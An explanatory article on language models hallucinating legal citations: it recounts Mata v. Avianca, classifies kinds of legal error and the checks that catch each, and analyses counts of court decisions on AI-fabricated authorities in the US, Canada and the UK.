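# Hallucinated Citations and Legal Errors in Language Models, and Why Law Is Harder to Train and Test Than Code

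## Legal citations, language models and the case of Mata v. Avianca

Language models are computer programs that generate text; OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers, judges and people who represent themselves in court increasingly use them to draft legal documents. The drafts read well, but some cite court decisions that do not exist, misquote real ones, or get the law wrong. Such errors are called hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or have no support in its sources. In legal work, a hallucination is often a fabricated citation, which refers to a case, statute or other authority that does not exist. It can also be a misrepresentation, which cites a real authority for a point that is not in it.

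These errors became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database of court decisions about such errors, lists an Australian appeal from a few weeks earlier in which a man without a lawyer relied on fictitious authorities. But later courts keep quoting *Mata*, and the judge's opinion describes, almost prompt by prompt, how the errors happened.

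### How invented cases reached a federal court

On 27 August 2019 a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued in July 2020, but the airline had filed for bankruptcy that May, and American law automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, a rule called the automatic stay. Mata dropped the suit and filed a new one on 2 February 2022, almost two and a half years after the flight. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries to international air passengers, allows two years. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case as too late. Mata's best hope was to show that the bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the two-year period.

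Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did the research. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's account with Fastcase, a legal research service, gave him limited access to federal decisions. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was "like a super search engine". According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Schwartz first told the chatbot to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". It did so without citing any cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and the chatbot, Castel wrote, "complied by making them up". In none of the prompts Castel quotes did Schwartz ask whether the argument was right.

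The result was Peter LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), filed with the court on 1 March. LoDuca signed it because Schwartz had no right to appear in that court. He checked the style and grammar but read none of the cases. The document's central passage is a quotation of more than 200 words from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. In the quotation, the judges consider exactly Mata's problem and answer, "We agree." In support, they cite their own earlier decision in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the brief also quotes at length. Neither decision exists. There is a real *Zicherman*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1996, but it concerns the damages that a dead passenger's relatives can recover and does not involve bankruptcy.

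Avianca's lawyers specialised in aviation law, which helped them spot the fake cases. One of them, Bart Banino, said in CBS News' *A lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing* that "we didn't recognize any of the cases" and that the firm suspected a chatbot. Their reply brief of 15 March listed seven decisions that they could not find, and added that the few real cases Mata cited did not support his points. Castel searched too and could not find them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

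The lawyers could have admitted the problem at this point, but LoDuca asked for more time. He said he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated as though they were the decisions, and attributed them to an unnamed "online database". Schwartz had by then searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he did not mention this.

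The excerpts contain errors that a careful reader would notice. *Varghese* begins as what seems to be a widow's claim over a death and turns into a man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. Charlotin counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata*.

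Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023), of 4 May, required LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. The truth came out only after this order, when Schwartz's *Affidavit* (2023) listed six nonexistent cases and attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It is natural to ask a chatbot to check its own output, but ChatGPT falsely replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was on both Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

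On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the writer of a fake opinion. Law360's page *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* records that they apologised to Mata and seven judges two weeks later. Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, which predates chatbots. Under Rule 11, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims. Castel found bad faith because LoDuca had made no inquiry, and because both men avoided the facts and misled the court afterwards. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. The same day, in a separate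 ruling, he dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

### What a citation does

American courts decide cases partly by following earlier ones. A lawyer who wants a judge to accept that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for filing a lawsuit therefore has to cite a case in which a court accepted this. The citation gives the argument the earlier court's authority and lets a sceptical reader find the decision and check it.

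One of Castel's footnotes corrects ChatGPT's first answer to Schwartz and cites a real case on time limits for air passengers, *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.*, 132 F.3d 138, 144 (2d Cir. 1998). The citation has the following parts.

| Part | In this citation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | Fishman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc. | The passenger and the airline she sued |
| Volume | 132 | The volume of the series that prints the decision |
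| Reporter | F.3d | The series: the Federal Reporter, third series, for federal appeals courts |
| First page | 138 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 144 | The exact page that supports the lawyer's statement |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York |
| Year | 1998 | When the court decided the case |

The fake citation, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), has the same format as a real one. Someone has to look it up to discover that it is wrong. Volume 925 is a real book, but page 1339 is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a different court's decision that begins on page 1291. The docket number on the *Varghese* excerpt, which a court uses to file a case, belongs to a suit against the US Attorney General.

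### Holding, precedent and good law

Finding a real case at the cited address shows only that the case exists. A lawyer also needs to know its holding, the point of law that the court decided and that later courts may have to follow. Jacobs (1998) wrote the court's opinion in *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc*, a case about a two-year-old girl whom a stewardess had scalded with a hot compress. Her family sued two years and three months after the flight. They argued that the time limit should have been paused because she was a child, as New York law normally provides. The court disagreed. It found the treaty's wording open to two readings, but the minutes of the negotiations showed that the drafters had considered and rejected a clause that would have let local pausing rules apply. The opinion also contains much that is not part of the holding. For example, Jacobs remarks that an earlier case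 about an airport search might have come out differently if the search had been unreasonably rough. A brief that cited *Fishman* as deciding that point would misrepresent the case.

A precedent is an earlier decision that guides a later court. Whether the later court must follow it depends largely on jurisdiction, meaning which courts have authority over which places and disputes. The Second Circuit sits directly above Castel's court, so its holdings bind him. It often marks them with explicit wording, as in *Cohen v. American Airlines, Inc* (2021), where it used the words "we hold" to rule that the two-year limit applies. *Varghese* was attributed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Even a genuine ruling from that court could only have persuaded Castel, not bound him. The Ninth Circuit (2016), on the west coast, sided with passengers in a dispute over the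 same article of the treaty, but it marked its decision as "not precedent", which gives the ruling even less weight.

A real case addressed the question that Schwartz typed into ChatGPT. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, a passenger to Jamaica argued that American Airlines' bankruptcy had extended his two-year deadline to sue. The court disagreed and dismissed his claim. A neighbouring trial court's decision cannot bind Castel's court, but with a proper search Schwartz would have found *Ireland* and seen that he was in trouble.

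Finally, an authority has to be good law, meaning that no later court or legislature has overruled, repealed or replaced it. *Fishman* cites three trial-court decisions that had read the treaty the other way and allowed local pausing rules. All three are real, and their citations are accurate. Two of them, *Halmos* and *Joseph*, come from the Manhattan court, where *Fishman* is now binding, so they are no longer good law there on that point. The third, *Flanagan*, comes from California, where Second Circuit decisions are not binding, so a lawyer there might still be able to rely on it.

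Commercial databases sell warnings about how later courts have treated a case. A Westlaw printout of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, carries a yellow flag because a federal court in Wyoming "distinguished" it in 2025, meaning that the court found its own case different enough not to follow *Mata*. That does not make *Mata* bad law, but a lawyer who sees the flag still has to read further.

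### Where to look up American case law

The standard legal research databases, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw and LexisNexis' Lexis, require paid subscriptions. PACER, the federal courts' online system for case files, charges fees for access. CourtListener, from the nonprofit Free Law Project, is free. Some citations are tied to one of these services. For example, the invented case *Martinez v. Delta Airlines* had the number 2019 WL 4639462, where "WL" stands for Westlaw, and a reader without a Westlaw account can't easily check what the number refers to.

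Liu and colleagues describe checking citations as a largely manual process for attorneys, law clerks and judges, and note that people without lawyers usually lack access to the commercial databases. Schwartz's firm had neither Westlaw nor Lexis, but this is a weak excuse because he told Castel he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision.

### How a language model produces text

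A language model calculates how likely each possible fragment (a word or part of one) is to come next in the text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A newspaper report on *Mata*, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, reasonably describes this as guessing which fragments should follow which. After "925 F.3d" a page number is very likely to come next, and the model supplies one without consulting volume 925.

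A language model guesses the next fragment of text well because of pretraining, in which developers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar, many facts and what a legal citation looks like, but it does not keep a collection of documents it can consult.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task has a right answer, the score can come from a verifier, which is a procedure, such as a set of software tests, that decides whether an answer is correct.

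Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and giving the results to the model before it answers. ChatGPT generated the cases that Schwartz thought it was retrieving. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that he told the court at the hearing that he believed ChatGPT was "obtaining these cases from some source I did not have access to".

An agent is a model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as search or a code runner and reading the results before choosing the next step. Liu and colleagues tested agents that could search a legal database to check citations. An agent can look up a citation, which the ChatGPT that Schwartz used did not do.

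### Running a program and testing an argument

Programmers who use the same models can run the code they get, an advantage Schwartz lacked. If it crashes or gives the wrong output, they can often tell within seconds. The model's developer can also use that result as a reward in training, repeatedly and at little cost.

Only a small part of the brief in *Mata* could be tested this way. A database search could have shown that *Varghese* did not exist. But even if every case in the brief had been real, the lawyers would still have disagreed about whether *Fishman*, a decision about a child under the older Warsaw Convention, settles how a bankruptcy affects the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention. No one can run that argument like code to see whether it passes. A judge had to read both sides and decide, which took from 1 March to 22 June, and an appeals court can overturn a trial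 judge's decision. Models have become very useful for writing code but still make up law. How much of that gap comes from the missing test, and how much from causes that are easier to fix, such as paywalls and lawyers who do not read the cases they cite?

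## Types of legal error and what it takes to catch each

*Varghese* was an easy error to catch because anyone who looked it up would have failed to find it. Other errors can be caught only by reading a real case closely, and some only by having an expert read the document. Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations in court filings into five types, which fill the first five rows of the table below. The other rows cover errors that a document can contain even when all its citations are accurate. The rows are ordered roughly from the least effort to catch to the most.

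| Error | What is wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case or statute | Looking up the citation |
| Mismatched case name | The name belongs to one case, the volume and page to another | Looking up the citation and comparing the names |
| Wrong pincite | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the statement | Reading the page |
| Altered quotation | The quoted words are not in the case | Reading the page, or searching the opinion for the exact words |
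| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the point | Reading the whole opinion |
| Outdated law | A later court has overruled the case, or a legislature has repealed the statute | Checking later history |
| Invented facts or testimony | The evidence is not in the record of the trial | Reading the record |
| Law of the wrong jurisdiction | The law is real but does not govern this dispute | Expert judgement |
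| False premise | The answer accepts a mistake in the question | Expert judgement |
| Omitted authority | The document leaves out a decision that the court must follow | Expert judgement and a fresh search |

### Looking up the citation

In 2025 a lawyer's petition to the Utah Court of Appeals credited the court with a decision it had never made, *Royer v. Nelson*, 2007 UT App 74, 156 P.3d 789. The Utah Court of Appeals (2025) recounted that the opposing lawyers could find the case only in ChatGPT. One search for the case would have been enough to catch the error. According to Charlotin, an unlicensed law clerk had typed the ChatGPT query, and neither of the petitioner's lawyers reviewed the petition before filing it.

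A mismatched name is a little harder to catch, because a search for the number finds a real case. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a state court decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, as 2019 WL 1396975. Liu and colleagues report that this number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. A brief in Hawaii cited *Greenspan v. Greenspan*. No Hawaii case has that name, but the volume and page numbers led to other real cases. Checking only that the numbers exist would not have caught either error.

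### Reading the cited page

*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, produced clear examples of a wrong pincite and an altered quotation. Derence Fivehouse had sued over a change in the drugs that the US military's health programme covers, and he wanted to add documents to the administrative record, the file the agency had before it when it made its decision. The government's lawyer, Rudy Renfer, opposed this. According to the court (2026), Renfer testified that he had saved another document over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. Fivehouse noticed the errors and told the court.

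Renfer cited pages 295 and 296 of a real decision, *Sierra Club v. United States Department of the Interior*, but the decision ends on page 295. The statement he cited it for appears nowhere in the opinion, so this was also a misrepresentation. If he had cited a wrong page inside the decision, someone would have had to read that page to notice. Judges rely on pincites, which give the specific page, to avoid searching a whole opinion for one sentence. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would "disregard" case citations without pincites.

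The altered quotation is from *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal*, a decision of the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind the North Carolina court. The Fourth Circuit wrote that review of an agency's action is "typically limited to the administrative record". In Renfer's version, also in quotation marks, review "is limited to the administrative record". Dropping "typically" turns a usual practice into a strict rule, which helped the side that wanted to keep documents out. Anyone who opened page 201 would have seen that the real passage goes on to explain that courts have generally been willing to look outside the record in a certain kind of environmental case.

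A word search exposes some false quotations even faster. Renfer's brief also put "mere allegations" and "must have considered" in quotation marks, and neither phrase appears in *Ohio Valley*. But a search doesn't show whether a change is harmful. To test checking software, Liu and colleagues altered quotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms, deliberately keeping the meaning. Those quotations are still false, but they wouldn't mislead a reader about the law.

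### Reading the whole opinion

To be sure that a case does not support a point, a checker may have to read all of it, since the support could be anywhere. Renfer cited *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* as a decision in which the Fourth Circuit upheld a refusal to consider extra evidence. The decision is actually about whether a trial court can review an opinion that the Fisheries Service issued to the Environmental Protection Agency. No part of it deals with adding documents to a record.

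Some misrepresentations state the opposite of what a court decided. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) describes a brief to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision that had reversed sanctions for lack of evidence of bad intent, but the court in *Lewis* had affirmed them.

Starting from real cases does not prevent such errors. Charlotin lists a Kentucky lawyer who researched relevant cases, entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight favourable arguments. His filing contained three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones.

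Even someone who knows the law well needs to read the cited case, because a brief can cite the wrong case for a correct point. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina considered Renfer's legal contentions valid, despite the false quotations and misstated holdings. An expert who read only his conclusions might not have objected.

### Checking later history

A checker who has read the case still has to find out whether it is good law. Charlotin uses the category "Outdated Advice" for filings that rely on law no longer in force. One entry is *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025 in which a lawyer relied on a repealed law, along with four fabricated cases and four misrepresented ones. The lawyer's side had to pay $28,000 in fines and costs.

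A repealed statute can be mistaken for an invented one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) took 400 answers by four models to Ukrainian legal questions and looked up the statutes they cited in an index built from court decisions. A small version of the index lacked 54 of the cited articles, all of which were real. A much larger version lacked only four. Two of these had numbers beyond the last article of their code, so the models had invented them. Another was a real article that no decision in the collection had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, whose number was within the code's range but which appeared in no edition of the official register, as would be expected if it had been repealed. A failed lookup therefore calls for further investigation, since it does not by itself prove that a model invented the article.

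### Checking the facts against the record

All of these checks compare a document with published law, so they would have missed the worst errors in the appeal of Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murder in New Mexico. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story from September 2026, Aarons told the state's Supreme Court that he had given the chatbot a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. He expected "a bulletproof summary".

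Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) uses the court's written order to list four witnesses invented in the lawyer's brief, including two police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three real people. It claimed that Danny Stanton had testified that Sandoval threatened him, and that Mariah Chavez had described the shooter's clothing and appearance. It also misrepresented two of the court's decisions.

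Aarons had the transcript he needed to find these errors. Searching it for the four names should have shown that no such witnesses had testified. Checking the false testimony attributed to real people would have taken longer, because he would have had to read what each of them said. He admitted that he had verified neither the facts nor the law.

Appeals courts normally work from the written record and do not hear the witnesses again, so a false summary can distort the judges' understanding of the whole trial. In this case the court noticed, held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also struck all the briefs and appointed a public defender, so the written arguments in Sandoval's appeal have to start again. Aarons had not told Sandoval about the false statements or the contempt proceedings.

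### Errors that only an expert would notice

The remaining errors can pass every check described so far. One, which Ovcharov calls "jurisdictional confusion", is applying rules from the wrong legal system. A model asked about the scalded girl in *Fishman* could have cited New York's rule for injured children accurately and still given the wrong answer, because the treaty governed her claim. Working out which law governs a dispute takes legal knowledge.

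A model can also go wrong by accepting a false premise in a question. Someone in Schwartz's position might ask how many months the airline's bankruptcy adds to the deadline. The question assumes that bankruptcy extends the deadline at all, and a model that answers with a number has accepted that assumption. This error can occur without any false citation, so a reader has to know enough to doubt the question in order to catch it.

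Omission is probably the hardest error to find, because there is nothing on the page to check. Suppose a model had written Mata's brief using only the bankruptcy statute, which halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and the treaty's two-year limit. It could have quoted both correctly and concluded that the statute pauses the two-year limit. Each citation would pass a lookup, a reading and a check of later history, yet the brief would leave out *Fishman*, which a judge in Manhattan has to follow. If the brief had also relied on *Halmos*, one of the older decisions that allowed local pausing rules, a checker would have found *Fishman* through the later history of *Halmos*. Without such a lead, someone has to research the question from scratch or already know the field.

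### When the cited cases are real

The lawyer Heather Hersh prepared the brief that misrepresented *Lewis*. Her colleague was appealing sanctions for suing without investigating the facts. The Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in the brief. One quotation was attributed to the opponent's brief and the others to real cases. Hersh gave two different wordings for what looks like the same sentence on page 836 of *Fox v. Vice*, a discrepancy that a careful reader could have noticed without opening the case.

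In the opinion, dated 18 February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases" instead of fake cases, which are easier to recognise. She gave no figures, and most of Charlotin's entries from early November 2025 include at least one invented authority. But her description fits some filings, such as those in *United States v. Burke*, a Florida case from May 2025, for which Charlotin lists 13 false quotations from cases, four misrepresented cases and no invented ones. The lawyer had used Westlaw's AI tools and a version of ChatGPT built for research.

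Bryan Garner, who writes about legal style, thinks that as lawyers learn to check that cases exist and legal AI tools improve, the errors most likely to reach a court will be ones like a real case "stretched past its holding" (*Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*). Lawyers made these errors long before chatbots, and often got away with them.

Errors about real cases can do more harm than invented cases because people are less likely to look for them. If the filing against Avianca had misdescribed real cases, the familiar names would not have made Avianca's lawyers suspicious, and finding the cases would have reassured them. In an Israeli case that Charlotin describes, a judge noticed a false quotation because it was attributed to one of her own judgments, but other judges can't rely on catching errors this way.

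Checking also takes more work, and that work often falls on someone other than the person who made the error. Hersh blamed inaccurate case summaries on public websites. The Fifth Circuit read the summaries that three of these sites gave for every case she had cited, found none of the false quotations, and fined her $2,500.

The greatest danger is that a judge will rely on the error. A false statement about a binding case can lead the judge to apply the wrong rule, and later readers may trust the ruling without checking the original case. Judges can also introduce such errors themselves. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from case law, which Charlotin attributes to AI.

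Not every subtle error does this much damage. Renfer's legal position was sound anyway, and an invented case can be worse than a misquotation if the whole argument depends on it. Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, but even they sometimes get past a judge. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, describes a dispute over a dog named Kyra in which a trial court's order cited two cases that did not exist. The other side first pointed out the error on appeal, and the lawyer who had cited the cases replied that both were valid.

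## Counting the errors that reach courts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he found little data on how common hallucinations were in legal work. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). After two years of rapid growth, the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. It is hard to tell whether models have become more accurate or lawyers more careful, because the database includes only errors that a court has written about.

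### What gets into the database

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. An entry is normally a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. A passing mention of AI or an accusation by the other side isn't enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. One entry may cover a single fake case or half a dozen. The total is therefore the number of decisions, not the number of fake citations or of lawyers punished.

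Charlotin can record an error only if someone notices it, a judge discusses it in writing, and he or his contacts find the decision. If the other side spots a fake case and the lawyer quietly withdraws the brief, there is no decision to record. In June 2025 the Houston Chronicle found 11 fake quotations attributed to real cases in a brief for the city's housing authority (Marks, 2025, *A legal filing by the Houston Housing Authority*). A newspaper's discovery doesn't qualify unless a court takes it up.

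Westlaw and Lexis put warnings on American decisions that discuss suspected hallucinated citations, so their totals can be checked against Charlotin's. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) compared the three in early June. The federal counts were close, at about 720 for Charlotin, 673 for Lexis and 645 for Westlaw. The state counts, in the same order, were about 340, 216 and 152. Charlotin probably has most of the federal decisions that discuss such errors, but the state count varies widely depending on who compiles it.

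### Is the number really falling?

Charlotin's total rose from 149 in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). In June 2026 Liu and colleagues described filings with hallucinated citations as "growing steadily". Their chart shows a cumulative total, which can't go down, and much of the period it covers came before the quarterly figures fell, so their description need not contradict those figures. Their count is also not independent of Charlotin's, because they merged his data into their own. Growth from year to year has continued too, since the four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, leaving 944 for all earlier years combined.

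Part of the fall could be due to delays in recording decisions. On 29 December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712. Charlotin now has 944 decisions from before 2026, so about 25% were missing at the time. If the third quarter of 2026 were equally incomplete, the true number would be about 500, and there would be no fall.

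That is probably too pessimistic. The third quarter had been over for almost eight weeks when Robert's article appeared, and late additions eventually taper off. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) put the total at 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026. That leaves 939 older decisions, just five fewer than in late November. The counts for the first two quarters are therefore probably close to final, but they differ by only 6%. The third quarter's count may still rise somewhat. The fourth quarter was little more than half over, and its most recent weeks will be the least complete, so its count of 117 is not yet very informative.

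Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. This is plausible, since a tool that looks up cases should invent fewer of them than the chatbot Schwartz used. But Liu and colleagues found no consistent improvement across ChatGPT models up to late 2025. Their experiment can't settle the question because it excludes models released in 2026, which would have produced some of the filings judges ruled on this summer.

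Another possibility is that fewer cases are being reported. In December 2025, when Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day, he told Bloomberg that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". Judges may also be tiring of dealing with AI errors. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a judge in Texas, complained that her busy court had few resources for finding them, let alone for surveying the case law about them. When a judge disregards a fake case without comment, the error goes uncounted, and nobody knows how often that happens. Repeating the comparison with the Westlaw and Lexis warnings would at least show whether Charlotin is missing more decisions than before.

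The most worrying explanation is that errors are becoming harder to notice. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. If more filings misdescribed cases without inventing quotations, courts would catch fewer errors even if lawyers made just as many.

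Of the 50 newest entries in a late January 2026 version of Charlotin's database, 47 included at least one fabricated case. Sixteen included a misrepresentation and 11 a false quotation, but just three involved only errors about real authorities. Invented cases are either still by far the most common error or the one courts notice most often. If the share of entries without an invented case has grown since January while the total fell, that would be good evidence of a shift away from invented cases.

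The number of decisions probably fell between the winter and the autumn, though by less than the 19% in the raw figures. The evidence doesn't show how much of the decline is due to better tools.

### Who makes the errors

Most entries involve people who represent themselves, known as pro se litigants in the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved pro se litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' share is high for people whose job includes checking authorities. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download date.

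The database does not record firm size, so Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked it up for 114 American cases decided up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices, another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers, and only two had more than a thousand. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%.

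Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would supply many of the errors even if every lawyer were equally careful. Their share of the errors therefore doesn't show that a lawyer working alone is many times more likely to file a fake case. A fair comparison would require the number of filings from firms of each size. But small firms do have less money for databases and fewer colleagues to check a draft, which probably makes some difference.

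There is even less evidence about which tools were used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or one of its models, and 14 mention Anthropic's Claude. Between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's or Lexis' AI tools. ChatGPT may appear most often simply because so many people use it. The figures do show that lawyers who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its output.

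### Canada and the United Kingdom

The United States accounts for about two thirds of Charlotin's entries, partly because its court records are easier to get. Counts from other countries help show how far the American pattern holds elsewhere.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot find a case. He is building a citation checker, so he has an interest in the problem, but his method is clear. He found 111 decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 that flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases. Seven of the decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 54 decisions the court did not identify the fake cases, so the true number is probably higher than 211. Unlike Charlotin, he included the 29 decisions in which the court reached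 no conclusion about whether AI was responsible.

The British count is broader still, because it includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones. Lee (2026), a barrister, knew of only two or three cases in February 2025, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached its hundredth entry in October. Employment tribunals account for 24 entries, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes such as tax and immigration appeals, accounts for 21. People often appear in these tribunals without a lawyer.

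| Count | Country | Entries | People without a lawyer | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaquill, from Charlotin's data | United States | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| Macintosh Zheng | Canada | 111 | 78% | Not given |
| Lee | United Kingdom | 100 | 64% | 18% |

People without lawyers make up the majority in all three countries, but the exact percentages are hard to compare. For example, Lee counts lawyers who represent themselves as people without a lawyer and puts 18% of his entries in a mixed or unclear group.

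The totals also depend on what is counted. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026) reports the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of cases affected by problems with AI in 2026. That count isn't limited to fabricated citations. In one alarming case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge "weep".

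### Errors by prosecutors and judges

In autumn 2026 the High Court in London heard a challenge to the prosecution of a boy accused of raping his sister when he was 11 and she was seven. A senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had recorded the reasons for continuing. Her record cited three times a 2024 decision called *R v J*, which does not exist. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the lawyer later said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the legal points she had attributed to *R v J*.

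The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge because they found that the principles in the record were not wrong in law. They did not say where *R v J* had come from. According to EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026), the Guardian reported that an AI-generated search summary may have supplied it. Under Charlotin's rules, the database would normally exclude a decision that doesn't discuss AI, however suspicious the citation.

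This was the CPS's second such embarrassment in a few months. In July it had admitted citing hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal. There were two, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026), and the errors came to light before the hearing. The written record in the boy's case was an internal decision to prosecute. Courts never examine most such decisions, and the court examined this one only because his side sued.

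Judges have made similar mistakes. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft faulty orders. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee press release, the orders misquoted state law, referred to people unconnected to the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants. Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges withdrew their rulings after the parties pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that the judges said the drafts had not gone through their chambers' usual review.

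Wingate's case concerned a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. On 22 October 2026, after he had withdrawn the order, the Fifth Circuit set aside his injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

A judge can also accept fake cases cited by a party. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in which a trial judge had sided with a party who seems to have relied on fake cases. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes the order as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. The losing side had to appeal to get it corrected, which many people can't afford to do.

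### What share of filings contain errors?

Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) likewise compares the total, then 719, to "a drop in the ocean" of American lawsuits.

This is right about the errors that courts have caught and described. But nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many of the resulting errors go unnoticed, and we would need both numbers to work out how risky it is to use AI for legal work. If lawyers now use AI for millions of filings, a few thousand bad ones would suggest that they are mostly careful, though if courts catch only one error in fifty, there are fifty times as many errors as they have caught.

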